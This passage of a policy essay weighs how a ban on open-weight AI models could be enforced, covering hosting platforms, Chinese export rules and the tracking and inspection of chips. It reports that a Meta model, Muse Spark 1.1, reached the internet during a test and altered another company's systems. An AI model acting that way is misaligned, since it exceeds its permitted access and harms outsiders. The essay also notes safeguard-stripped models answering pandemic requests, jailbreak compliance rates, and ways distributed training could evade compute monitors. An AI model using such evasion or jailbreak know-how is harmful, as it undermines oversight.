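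The criminal cases have lasted longer. In 2024, a Dutch court sentenced one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. American prosecutors charged another, Roman Storm, with three counts of conspiracy. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that a jury convicted him in August 2025 of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on whether he had conspired to launder money or violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on the other two counts.

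Prosecutors presented Storm as the operator of a business and accused him of knowingly helping criminals hide more than $1 billion. The jury did not convict him simply for writing code. But Storm says he faces up to 40 more years in prison "for writing open-source code" and for a protocol he doesn't control, according to CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm*. He has spent years in court over the boundary between writing a tool and running a service, and other developers can't be sure which side of it they are on.

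Developers of software for local AI could face the same uncertainty. A program that compresses lawful models will usually compress banned ones too, and BitTorrent software or a Tor relay can carry either. If a ban made it a crime to "facilitate" possession, developers of all these tools would have reason to worry. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by punishing only people who knowingly distribute a banned model or build a tool specifically to hide one. But GitHub's reaction in 2022 shows that a company may remove lawful code while it waits for the government to explain the rule.

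### Local use as a privacy tool

People who run an open-weight model at home don't have to share their data with third parties. The US telecommunications agency NTIA listed this privacy benefit in a 2024 report on such models. The agency recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks and not restrict the weights for the time being.

Businesses also benefit from running models on their own machines. Hugging Face did this with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that the model processed more than 17,000 recorded events and helped the company do in hours what would usually take days. None of the sensitive data had to leave Hugging Face's systems. A hospital or law firm that isn't allowed to send its files to outsiders could use a local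 model for the same reason.

Alex Gladstein, who has helped activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, argues in Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that privacy may be a matter of life and death for a dissident. He imagines a woman in Iran, India or Thailand who needs AI to plan the next day's protest. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude, the provider can read her questions, a spy or a dishonest employee can steal them, and a government can demand them. Hosted services also usually require a credit card, which many people under authoritarian rule don't have. She could use a downloaded model without going through a bank or getting the provider's consent.

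Gladstein concedes that the models small enough for a phone are not yet powerful enough to run the assistants that activists need, so his argument applies mainly to the larger models that a ban would probably cover. A ban with a high threshold would leave his dissident with a model that could translate a leaflet or edit a report, but perhaps not one that could build her an app. Running a model on her own laptop also can't protect her if the police seize the laptop unlocked or infect it with spyware. The government she opposes can get the same files too, and could use them to sort through intercepted messages without needing a provider that might refuse to help.

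### What hosted services keep and hand over

Providers of hosted models keep conversations so that customers can return to them, and to investigate misuse and train new models. Customers can only partly limit this. For example, OpenAI says it normally erases deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, but it makes exceptions for legal and security reasons.

The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted evidence of how people used ChatGPT. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. The order covered most consumer accounts but exempted enterprise and education customers. OpenAI appealed to the district judge and lost. Its duty to save new conversations ended in late September, but it had to keep what it had already preserved.

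The court also ordered OpenAI to give the Times and other plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. People reveal a lot about themselves in what they ask, so removing names and addresses does not make every conversation anonymous. None of these users had done anything wrong, and most had no part in the lawsuit, but their conversations became evidence because OpenAI had copies.

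Governments can also demand records. As Gladstein notes, OpenAI publishes reports on the requests it receives, and companies that want to stay in business in a country will comply with some of them. Providers increasingly know who their customers are. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking some organisations for a government-issued ID before letting them use certain advanced models through its developer interface.

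### The order to cut off foreign users

A government can also cut users off from a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that officials were concerned about a possible jailbreak, a way round the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. The department had reversed its decision on Fable 5 by 1 July.

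It was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it. Anthropic would have needed proof of nationality from every user to obey the order without switching the models off. An IP address shows roughly where someone is, unless they use a VPN, but not their citizenship. The order would have cut off a French engineer in California but not an American in Paris. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American AI companies were born abroad. Some have since become citizens, but the order would have locked many of the others out of the models they had built.

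People who ran downloaded models were unaffected. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under a licence that lets anyone use it, and advertised access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser present the release as a response to the order, although Z.ai must have trained the model well before then. If a ban had prevented such releases, users who lost access to Fable 5 could still have switched to other hosted models, but a government could have cut off access to those in the same way.

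The main safety argument for keeping a model hosted is also that it can be switched off. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, Anthropic could have switched the model off within hours to stop people from exploiting it. Nobody could have done that with published weights. But when a government is mistaken about a threat, switching a model off cuts off millions of people unnecessarily.

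### Which costs come with any ban?

These costs depend largely on where a government enforces the ban.

| Cost | A ban on publication alone | Added by duties on hosting platforms | Added by enforcement on networks and devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | None | None, if platforms scan only public files | Scanning of private messages, backups and drives |
| Anonymity | Developers of the largest models must identify themselves | Uploaders and perhaps downloaders lose it, if the law requires identity checks | Pressure to block Tor and VPNs, and legal risk for people who write such tools |
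| Local use | No new models above the threshold | Older banned models become harder to find | Local users risk searches of their computers, even if their models are lawful |

A ban on publishing weights can therefore avoid the damage to encryption and most of the damage to anonymity. But any ban that works will stop people from running the newest powerful models on their own machines. That loss would be small at first, since people could keep the models they already had unless the ban also covered possession, but it would grow for as long as hosted models kept improving. If all publication of new models had stopped in July 2026 and closed models had continued to improve at the same pace, open models' lag in cyber capabilities would grow from four to seven months to 28 to 31 months after two years.

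Its growth could slow if a treaty also halted the training of more powerful models, as MIRI's draft would, because that would hold back hosted models too. It could also slow if the threshold were a fixed amount of computing, because developers could keep publishing better models below that threshold. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in two years' time would be as capable as one trained with nine times as much computing today. However, regulators might respond by lowering the threshold, because dangerous abilities would also take less computing to produce.

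Hosted services could also replace some of the lost privacy. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, processes requests on servers designed to prevent even Apple's staff from reading them, and lets outside researchers inspect the software. A similar service could give a law firm much of the confidentiality of a local model. It would help a dissident less, because she would still need an account and a connection, and a government could block both. Misuse would also be harder to spot, since the provider couldn't read prompts. It could run an automatic filter on those servers to refuse dangerous requests, but it would have to decide whether the filter should ever report anyone.

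## Could enforcement stop at developers and hosting platforms?

A government could avoid most of the damage to encryption and anonymity if it didn't try to find every copy. It would forbid the developers of the most powerful models to publish weights, require hosting platforms to remove any that appeared, and forbid companies to offer the banned models to customers. Individuals who downloaded a banned model or ran one at home would break no law, so the police would have no reason to search their computers.

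| Who | Duty | How the government would check | What would escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer above the threshold | Don't publish weights, and guard them against theft | Inspect the company and watch for new releases | Stolen weights; developers outside the agreement |
| Model-sharing site | Remove banned models and their derivatives | Search the public site | Torrents, private groups and foreign sites |
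| Company that runs models for customers | Don't offer banned models | Read its list of models and test their answers | Small or foreign services that hide what they run |
| Company that runs models for its own staff | Don't use banned models | Audits and reports from employees | Some quiet use |
| Individual | None | No check | Every private copy |

### The case for a ban that leaks

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, defends an approach close to this one in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He thinks a ban on all open-weight models would be "a terrible idea". He wants the government to test open and closed models the same way and ban those that fail. His example is Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta. During a security test, it reached the internet because a contractor had set up the test wrongly, and it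 altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less thoroughly.

A common reply is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can strip them out, sometimes within minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy responds that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by training it further. They can, but the provider can refuse the training job or close the customer's account. A review of an open model would therefore have to test it with its safeguards removed, since attackers would use that version.

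MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, because people share published weights around the world in minutes. MacCarthy answers that governments also ban guns and child abuse images without catching every offender. He says people who want a banned model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on a cloud company's servers, and American law can reach both. He expects the ban to drive the model underground, where ordinary companies would avoid it as they avoid stolen credit cards.

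Enforcement against developers, hosting platforms and cloud providers would miss some people, because they can get weights through a torrent and run a small model on their own hardware. It would work better for a model the size of Kimi K3, which few people could run without renting a server.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, argues more modestly that a state can end corporate use of a model without stopping downloads. A company has auditors, insurers and employees who might report it, and few would risk prosecution to save money on software. Companies that offer models to customers already have to check the licence terms. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026).

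Peng and Mollick expect much the same result, with legitimate businesses giving up the model and determined individuals continuing to use it. Peng counts this as failure, but a government trying to slow down companies that build on other people's weights would get most of what it wanted.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, disagrees with MacCarthy more about the word "ban" than about what American hosts should be allowed to offer. In *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026), he calls a ban on Chinese models unenforceable, because dozens of sites offer them and a broad ban would also catch thousands of derivatives by unconnected developers. But he would let the Commerce Department set minimum safety scores for any model distributed through American cloud companies. Government testers found that DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94%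 of overtly malicious requests that used common tricks for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for similar American models. Fedasiuk acknowledges that his standard would exclude many Chinese models.

### How many companies would it cover?

Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. A ban at that level would have covered at most 100 developers, and probably a few dozen, since the big companies had each trained several of the models.

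A higher threshold would cover far fewer models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found four Chinese models with at least two trillion parameters (weights) in October 2026. They came from Moonshot, Baidu and Alibaba. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai had models near or above one trillion parameters and could reach two trillion with their next releases.

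Training a model above a fixed computing threshold gets cheaper over time. On the assumptions used earlier for the draft treaty, training with 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 hours of H100 time, on one chip or spread across many. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the chips would cost roughly $560,000, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. Thousands of organisations could afford that. Training with 10^26 FLOP would cost about $56 million, which far fewer could afford.

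A government could enforce a publication ban without a list of everyone who might train a large model. Training a model in secret wouldn't break the ban unless the company released it, and companies usually advertise their releases, so the government could identify the company without having monitored data centres in advance. That avoids much of the escalating surveillance that Narayanan and Kapoor expect from licensing. However, the files would already be public by the time the government acted, so the penalty has to deter the release, and it would deter a company with offices and customers better than an anonymous group.

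Nobody has published a full count of hosts. Fedasiuk writes of "dozens of mirrors and third-party platforms" for DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Many of the larger American hosts are easy to identify because they signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 industry letter published by Microsoft. The signatories include Hugging Face, GitHub and Ollama, which distribute models, and Amazon, Google, Together AI and Fireworks AI, which run them for customers. A few dozen developers and a few dozen hosts would make roughly 100 companies to supervise, though that is a guess.

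Use is concentrated too. Fedasiuk reports more than 700 million downloads of Qwen models, and says that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later. Download counts exaggerate the number of users because automated systems download the same files repeatedly. Still, an agreement that left out a few Chinese developers would miss much of what people use.

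Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, the most important hosting platform, for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. Nvidia needs government licences to sell its chips abroad, so it would find it hard to ignore a removal order. It would also have a reason to lobby against one, because wider use of open models increases demand for its chips, as Shivam points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. An American order to Nvidia would have no effect on ModelScope, the model-sharing site that Alibaba runs in China.

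### Removing files on notice or screening every upload

Lawmakers could require hosts either to remove banned models when notified or to screen uploads. The first duty would work like the American copyright procedure, except that a regulator would send the notices. Under the second, the host would check every upload against the list of banned models before anyone could download it.

Screening uploads is faster than waiting for a regulator to send a notice. Even in two days, a popular model could spread, as the Liberator gun files did before the State Department acted. But screening catches only models whose fingerprints are already on the list, so a developer could still break the ban with a new model. The regulator could require developers to deposit fingerprints of their unreleased models, so that hosts would recognise a stolen copy the first time someone uploaded it.

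A duty to screen uploads is a form of general monitoring, though it does little harm to privacy on a public model-sharing site. The danger is that the law could define "host" too broadly. Hugging Face lets customers keep private repositories, and the signatories of the industry letter include Dropbox and Box, which mainly store people's private files. If the law treated all these companies as hosts, a rule about publishing would require them to search private storage. A notice-and-removal rule is harder to extend to private files, because a regulator can send a notice only about a file that somebody has already found.

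Liability rules can have the same effect as a duty to screen. If a host faces a penalty for any banned file on its servers, even one it didn't know about, its safest course is to scan everything and delete whatever looks doubtful. The protection for hosts in Britain's law on abuse-image models avoids this problem.

Outside parties can search public repositories without relying on the host. Fedasiuk reports that Protect AI, a security company, had identified more than 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. A regulator could scan for banned weights in the same way and send notices about what it found. Fedasiuk also proposes that the Commerce Department require model-sharing sites to document where models come from and scan for known signs of tampering. He concedes that sophisticated attackers would move to sites outside American reach, and that each new requirement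 might also push honest developers to less regulated hosts, possibly Chinese ones that screen nothing.

### China's draft export rules

China came close to testing developer-level controls in 2026. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Companies would need a licence to export the "core technologies" of the most advanced models, including their weights, source code and architecture.

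A model would fall under the rule if it passed any one of three tests. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, joins the tests with "or", and ChinaTalk reads them the same way. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) instead says the rule covers models that were trained on "important data" and also passed one of the tests. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Beijing firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, like Akin, treats important data as a separate ground for control, so a model trained only on ordinary data could still need a licence.

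| Test | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 FLOP of training | None; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 | Misses large models trained with limited computing |
| At least two trillion parameters | Four | Developers can build a model just below the limit |
| In the global top ten | Unclear | No official ranking; a model could qualify on one narrow measure |

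The parameter test matters most for now because many Chinese companies use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model is active for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion weights, and its name suggests that about 95 billion are active at once. Training it on 35 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of China's threshold. If all its weights were active, the same training would take about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A global ban that counted only FLOP would miss models like this unless its limit were much lower than China's.

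The top-ten test is much vaguer. According to ChinaTalk, a model could qualify on overall performance, specialised ability, number of calls worldwide, safety, training efficiency or some other measure. Ranking organisations often disagree, and a popular but fairly weak model could qualify on number of calls alone.

Despite these controls, the draft would not ban publishing weights. The commerce ministry said that technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and that new open-source releases would get automatic licences, so exports could go ahead "upon registration" (Global Times, *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). Oddly, a company that installed a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would need an ordinary licence, while a company that published the same weights might get one automatically. The rules would not cover access through an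 app or a developer interface.

The government would still learn of each release in advance, and could later make approval harder. Shivam reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post it was unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't stopping open models now but is making clear that it can.

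One part of the system took effect on 16 October and requires Chinese companies to register before they export any of the listed technologies. Jincheng Tongda & Neal say this includes licensing a model's weights for use abroad. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. Companies have to judge for themselves whether they need to register, and registering does not itself grant permission to export.

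The consultation closed on 15 November. The next day, Alibaba launched the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max but kept its weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships (Stan 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The company promised smaller versions soon. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

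Ding and Anderson connect these decisions to the draft rules, mainly because of the timing, but Alibaba had other possible motives. It sells access to Qwen4-Max, and keeping the weights closed means customers must buy that access from Alibaba instead of running the model themselves. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* covers the launch without mentioning the export rules, though it mentions worries about the security risks of open weights. If the draft influenced Alibaba, a government kept a very large model's weights off the internet by supervising one company, before the rule was final. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a law firm briefing dated 3 December, still described the changes as a proposal.

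### The American argument over Chinese models

The United States has considered rules that would reach individual users. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit the import of AI technology developed in China. It made no exception for individuals, so downloading a Chinese model could have counted as importing one. The bill borrowed its penalties from export control law, which allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wilful violations. To catch downloaders, prosecutors would have needed records from hosting sites or internet providers. Congress did not pass the bill.

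Restricting Chinese models came up again in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against foreign developers that trained their models on American models' answers, which he called theft. Sharma writes that the administration was reportedly considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts trade with the companies named on it, or issuing an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The order would have enforced restrictions through hosting platforms, but its effect on ordinary uploaders would have depended on whether a host was liable for files it didn't know about.

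The industry letter of 24 July responded to these plans. Its more than 230 signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, because security teams need models as capable as the ones attackers use and relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. The first argument supports giving weights to defenders, but a developer could do that under contract without publishing them. That would help a large security company more than a small business that couldn't get a contract. Many of the signatories make money from open models, as cloud companies, chipmakers or startups.

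OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but the article is hostile and its full headline accuses the company of wanting to "ban everything that makes them good". Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and in June it complained to a Senate committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation campaign against it, so its commercial interests differ from those of most signatories.

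The administration then started a voluntary safety review of advanced models. Few details are public, but MacCarthy says it "apparently" leaves out open-weight models, partly because Nvidia and a new startup lobby, the Little Tech Association, had campaigned for them. If so, the review excludes the models that developers can't withdraw after release.

Congress's restrictions have been more cautious than Hawley's bill. Sharma thinks a true ban on downloads might not be lawful, and says every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. The defence bill of December 2025, for instance, ordered the removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. A government can enforce such rules by checking its own computers and contractors. Washington's main new restriction on Chinese developers since then is on computing. According to VOA's *US curbs on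 overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November covers overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, not the files those companies publish.

### What would still get through

Even if every large developer obeyed the ban, someone might steal a model's weights, and this risk grows with the number of developers. Suppose 20 companies hold banned models, and each has an independent 1% annual chance of a leak. The chance of at least one leak is then 18% in the first year and 63% over five years. If each company's annual chance is 5%, the chance of at least one leak in the first year is 64%. The ban would therefore also have to set security standards, and governments would have to inspect the companies to enforce them.

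After a leak, the narrow ban would keep the model off the main sites and out of commercial services, but people would still share it through torrents, as they did with LLaMA. The ban would therefore prevent much of the use of a model as large as Kimi K3, but for a small model it would prevent mostly casual use. A government that had promised to leave individuals alone would then face pressure to break that promise, and the pressure would be harder to resist if the leaked model were more dangerous.

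Hosts outside the agreement are a larger problem for everyday enforcement. MacCarthy considers foreign companies and servers the real obstacle and proposes cooperation, above all with China. He notes that the United States and China already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres. He would also require every model on the American market, open or closed, to meet American safety rules, which would give Washington something to bargain with. This could put pressure even on a developer that gives its weights away, such as Moonshot, because it also sells access to its models. According to Sharma, that revenue has reportedly tripled since Moonshot released Kimi K3.

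An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the developers named here, but other countries would have reasons to stay out. Sharma describes how governments in Southeast Asia build regional models on both American and Chinese weights to avoid depending on either country. Malaysian officials have called Chinese open-weight models "something you can control". A state that feared losing access to hosted models, as foreigners briefly lost access to Anthropic's in June, might decide to host banned weights for its own security. Members of the agreement could block its hosting sites, and the British evidence on piracy suggests that blocking all the main ones together would discourage many people. Blocking would not require reading anyone's files, though VPN users would get round it.

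The ban would also not cover models that are already public. Last October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, as Ding and Anderson report. Removing that model from Hugging Face now would make it harder for new attackers to find, but hackers who already have it could keep using it.

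## Could enforcement stop at chips and data centres?

A hacker who already has a large banned model still needs a cluster of expensive AI chips to run it, so a government could look for the chips instead of the files. It would have to supervise the companies that own big clusters, but it wouldn't need to search anyone's disk or messages.

### Why chips are easier to find than files

Nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a file. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the most advanced processors, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of those processors. Three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, argues that governments could use these bottlenecks to track every new AI chip from the factory to a supervised data centre, and to halt production if tracking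 failed.

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch found the buildings that house just 15% of the total, but it looked only for large sites and used public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the remaining chips to an owner, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

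Investigators can recognise a data centre from outside mainly by its cooling equipment and electricity use, and both shrink with the cluster.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on other buildings | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
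| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Little; the cluster fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| 16 | About 16 kilowatts | Nothing distinctive | Unknown |

The first three rows come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the last row scales the power in proportion. They think satellites can reliably find clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, as long as nobody is trying to hide them. They couldn't rule out a state hiding a cluster of up to 100,000.

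Satellite pictures of cooling towers reveal almost nothing about private individuals, but they can reliably find only clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. MIRI's draft treaty would require registration above 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster that small uses about as much power as two home car chargers, so to find it from electricity records, an enforcer would have to search the records of ordinary homes and shops, which would be another form of general monitoring.

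### What cluster owners would have to declare

MIRI's draft relies mostly on paperwork, inspections and informants to find the smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit and place it in a declared facility. Big data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

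Each country would submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the approval of the treaty's technical body. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction, so that nobody could secretly repair it.

Authorities would check these declarations against several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors. They could also interview data-centre technicians and pose as buyers or sellers on the black market. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China.

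The register would record chips and their owners, not what anyone asks a model. Sales records could reveal more about individuals, because the draft would monitor chip sales above one H100-equivalent, including sales to a researcher who buys two AI chips for a workstation. The draft would not register every such sale, partly because Scher and colleagues expect few chips to remain unregistered once the larger clusters are on the register.

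A country that suspected a hidden cluster elsewhere could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. But each inspection would need the consent of the whole executive council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory.

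The draft would also protect whistleblowers. It would void confidentiality agreements that stopped employees from reporting violations, ban retaliation against them and their families, and offer them asylum. The United States is considering a narrower version for smuggled chips. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that resulted from their information. When the article appeared, the Senate had passed the bill but the House had not. Whistleblowing is one of the least intrusive ways to find a hidden cluster because it starts with a particular suspicion, although a large reward might encourage false reports.

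### Kimi K3 and the memory limit

The original draft limited only a cluster's computing speed. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes on the total memory of a cluster's AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. A cluster that exceeded either limit would have to register.

MIRI was worried about distributed training, in which many small sites train one model together over the internet. An evader could keep every site below the speed limit and, if inspectors found one, deny that it was part of a network. In the simplest version, each site has to hold the whole model, so limiting memory makes the sites less useful. MIRI's simulations suggest that the memory limit would nearly double the evader's costs and require five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit each of the tens of thousands of sites. Rahman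 (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also recommends forensic accounting, which could expose the purchases behind such a network.

MIRI designed the memory limit to stop secret training, but it would also affect people who run large models. Running Kimi K3 at full speed requires keeping all 1.56 terabytes of its published files in the chips' own memory. A server with eight of AMD's MI325X chips has enough memory (2.048 terabytes), but its speed is only about 10.6 H100-equivalents. Under the original definition, a company could have run Kimi K3 on that server without registering the server.

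| Model | Size | Hardware that could run it at full speed | Would the owner have to register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 terabytes | Eight MI325X chips | Yes, because of the memory limit |
| Kimi K3 at 2.5 bits per weight | About 875 gigabytes | Twelve H100s, with 960 gigabytes | No |
| Compressed Mistral-7B | 4.4 gigabytes | A laptop | No |

The limit would therefore cover the full model but not a compressed copy. Twelve H100s would cost about $375,000 at the price Scher and colleagues give for 16, which is too much for nearly all hobbyists but affordable for a small company or a criminal group. Someone willing to accept slow answers could instead keep the full model in a server's ordinary memory, which the limit doesn't count.

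Apple has sold a version of its Mac Studio desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory that the main and graphics processors share. MIRI's definition doesn't specify whether this counts as "accelerator memory". Four of these machines linked together could hold all of Kimi K3, and they would need registration only if the shared memory counts.

Registration alone also wouldn't stop a company from using a banned model. MIRI's draft allows people to run existing models in monitored facilities, so its inspectors mainly need to know whether a cluster is training something new. Inspectors enforcing a publication ban would also have to know which model a cluster was running.

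### Checking which model a cluster runs

An inspector could find this out by reading everything that passed through the machine, but that would expose customers' conversations. Researchers are working on ways to check a cluster without doing so. One approach would combine a record of the cluster's traffic with a later test:

1. A device at the edge of the cluster records what goes in and out, and gives the inspectors a hash of each batch, so that the operator can't secretly change the record later.
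2. The inspectors choose a few batches at random.
3. A sealed computer that both sides trust runs the operator's declared model on the same inputs.
4. It tells the inspectors only whether the outputs match.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) focuses on the recording step, which would supply the evidence for later tests. Such a system could expose an operator who declared a lawful model but ran Kimi K3, because the two models would give different answers. The inspectors wouldn't need to see any of the questions.

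The system would still create some risk for users. Somebody would have to keep the original conversations, including ones the provider would otherwise have deleted, until the inspectors had chosen their sample. A court could demand them, as one did in the New York Times' case against OpenAI. Keeping the records for a day instead of a year would reduce this risk. A law firm that ran a large model on its own server to protect its clients would also have to attach the recording device and trust that nobody had tampered with the sealed computer.

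Another approach is to limit what the hardware can do. Training usually needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing a data centre into small groups of machines, each with just enough memory and outside bandwidth to run models up to a fixed size. Inspectors could check the equipment and the volume of traffic without recording any prompts. This would protect users' privacy better, but it would do little to enforce a publication ban. In Lucid's example, a group can run a model of about 6 trillion weights, so it could easily run Kimi K3 too.

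Slow connections may not prevent training for long, either. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* discusses DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately and compare results only occasionally, for example after every 100 steps. The *Alignment Forum* post *Can Governments Quickly and Cheaply Slow AI Training?* suggests that training would hardly slow unless inspectors also used three checks that need more work: rerunning outputs very accurately, wiping the chips' memory often, and obtaining reliable proof of how the chips' capacity was being used.

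Until such tools are ready, MIRI's draft would rely on inspectors inside data centres and require any chips they could not verify to be switched off. Inspectors would also get supervised access to the data used in larger training runs, which might include health records and other personal information. The draft would require logs of who looked at the data and forbid inspectors to take it away.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

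Many users of large clusters rent them, so some proposals would make cloud companies verify their customers' identities. Koopmanschap and Barten found this requirement in two of the eight proposals they compared. MIRI's draft would monitor the chips directly instead.

A know-your-customer check reveals who is renting computing power, how they pay and how much they use, but it doesn't have to reveal what they use it for. Most cloud customers already pay with a card in their own name, so those who now rent anonymously would lose the most privacy.

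The number of people affected depends on what triggers a check. At the rental price of $2 per chip per hour used earlier, 16 H100s cost $32 an hour, which a student could afford for an afternoon's experiment. Checking everyone who rented that many chips at once would therefore cover a lot of students and small companies. A check based on total use would cover fewer, because training with 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins, takes about 2,800 chip-hours, or $5,600.

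A total-use rule would work for training but not for running a banned model, which needs a lot of memory but may take very little time. At the same price per chip, a customer could rent an eight-chip server for six hours for $96, load Kimi K3 and delete it afterwards. To catch that customer, the law would have to require identification from everyone who rented more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, however briefly. It would also need some way to check which model they loaded.

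Customers could avoid either rule by splitting their work among several providers. The providers could detect this only by sharing their records, which would create a central database of who rents computing power. A less intrusive system would leave the records with each provider and require reports only on customers who crossed a high threshold, but it would miss more evasion.

Limiting the checks to foreigners could still affect everyone else. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training certain large models. A company would have to ask all its customers whether they were foreign to know which ones to verify.

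### Chips that report their location

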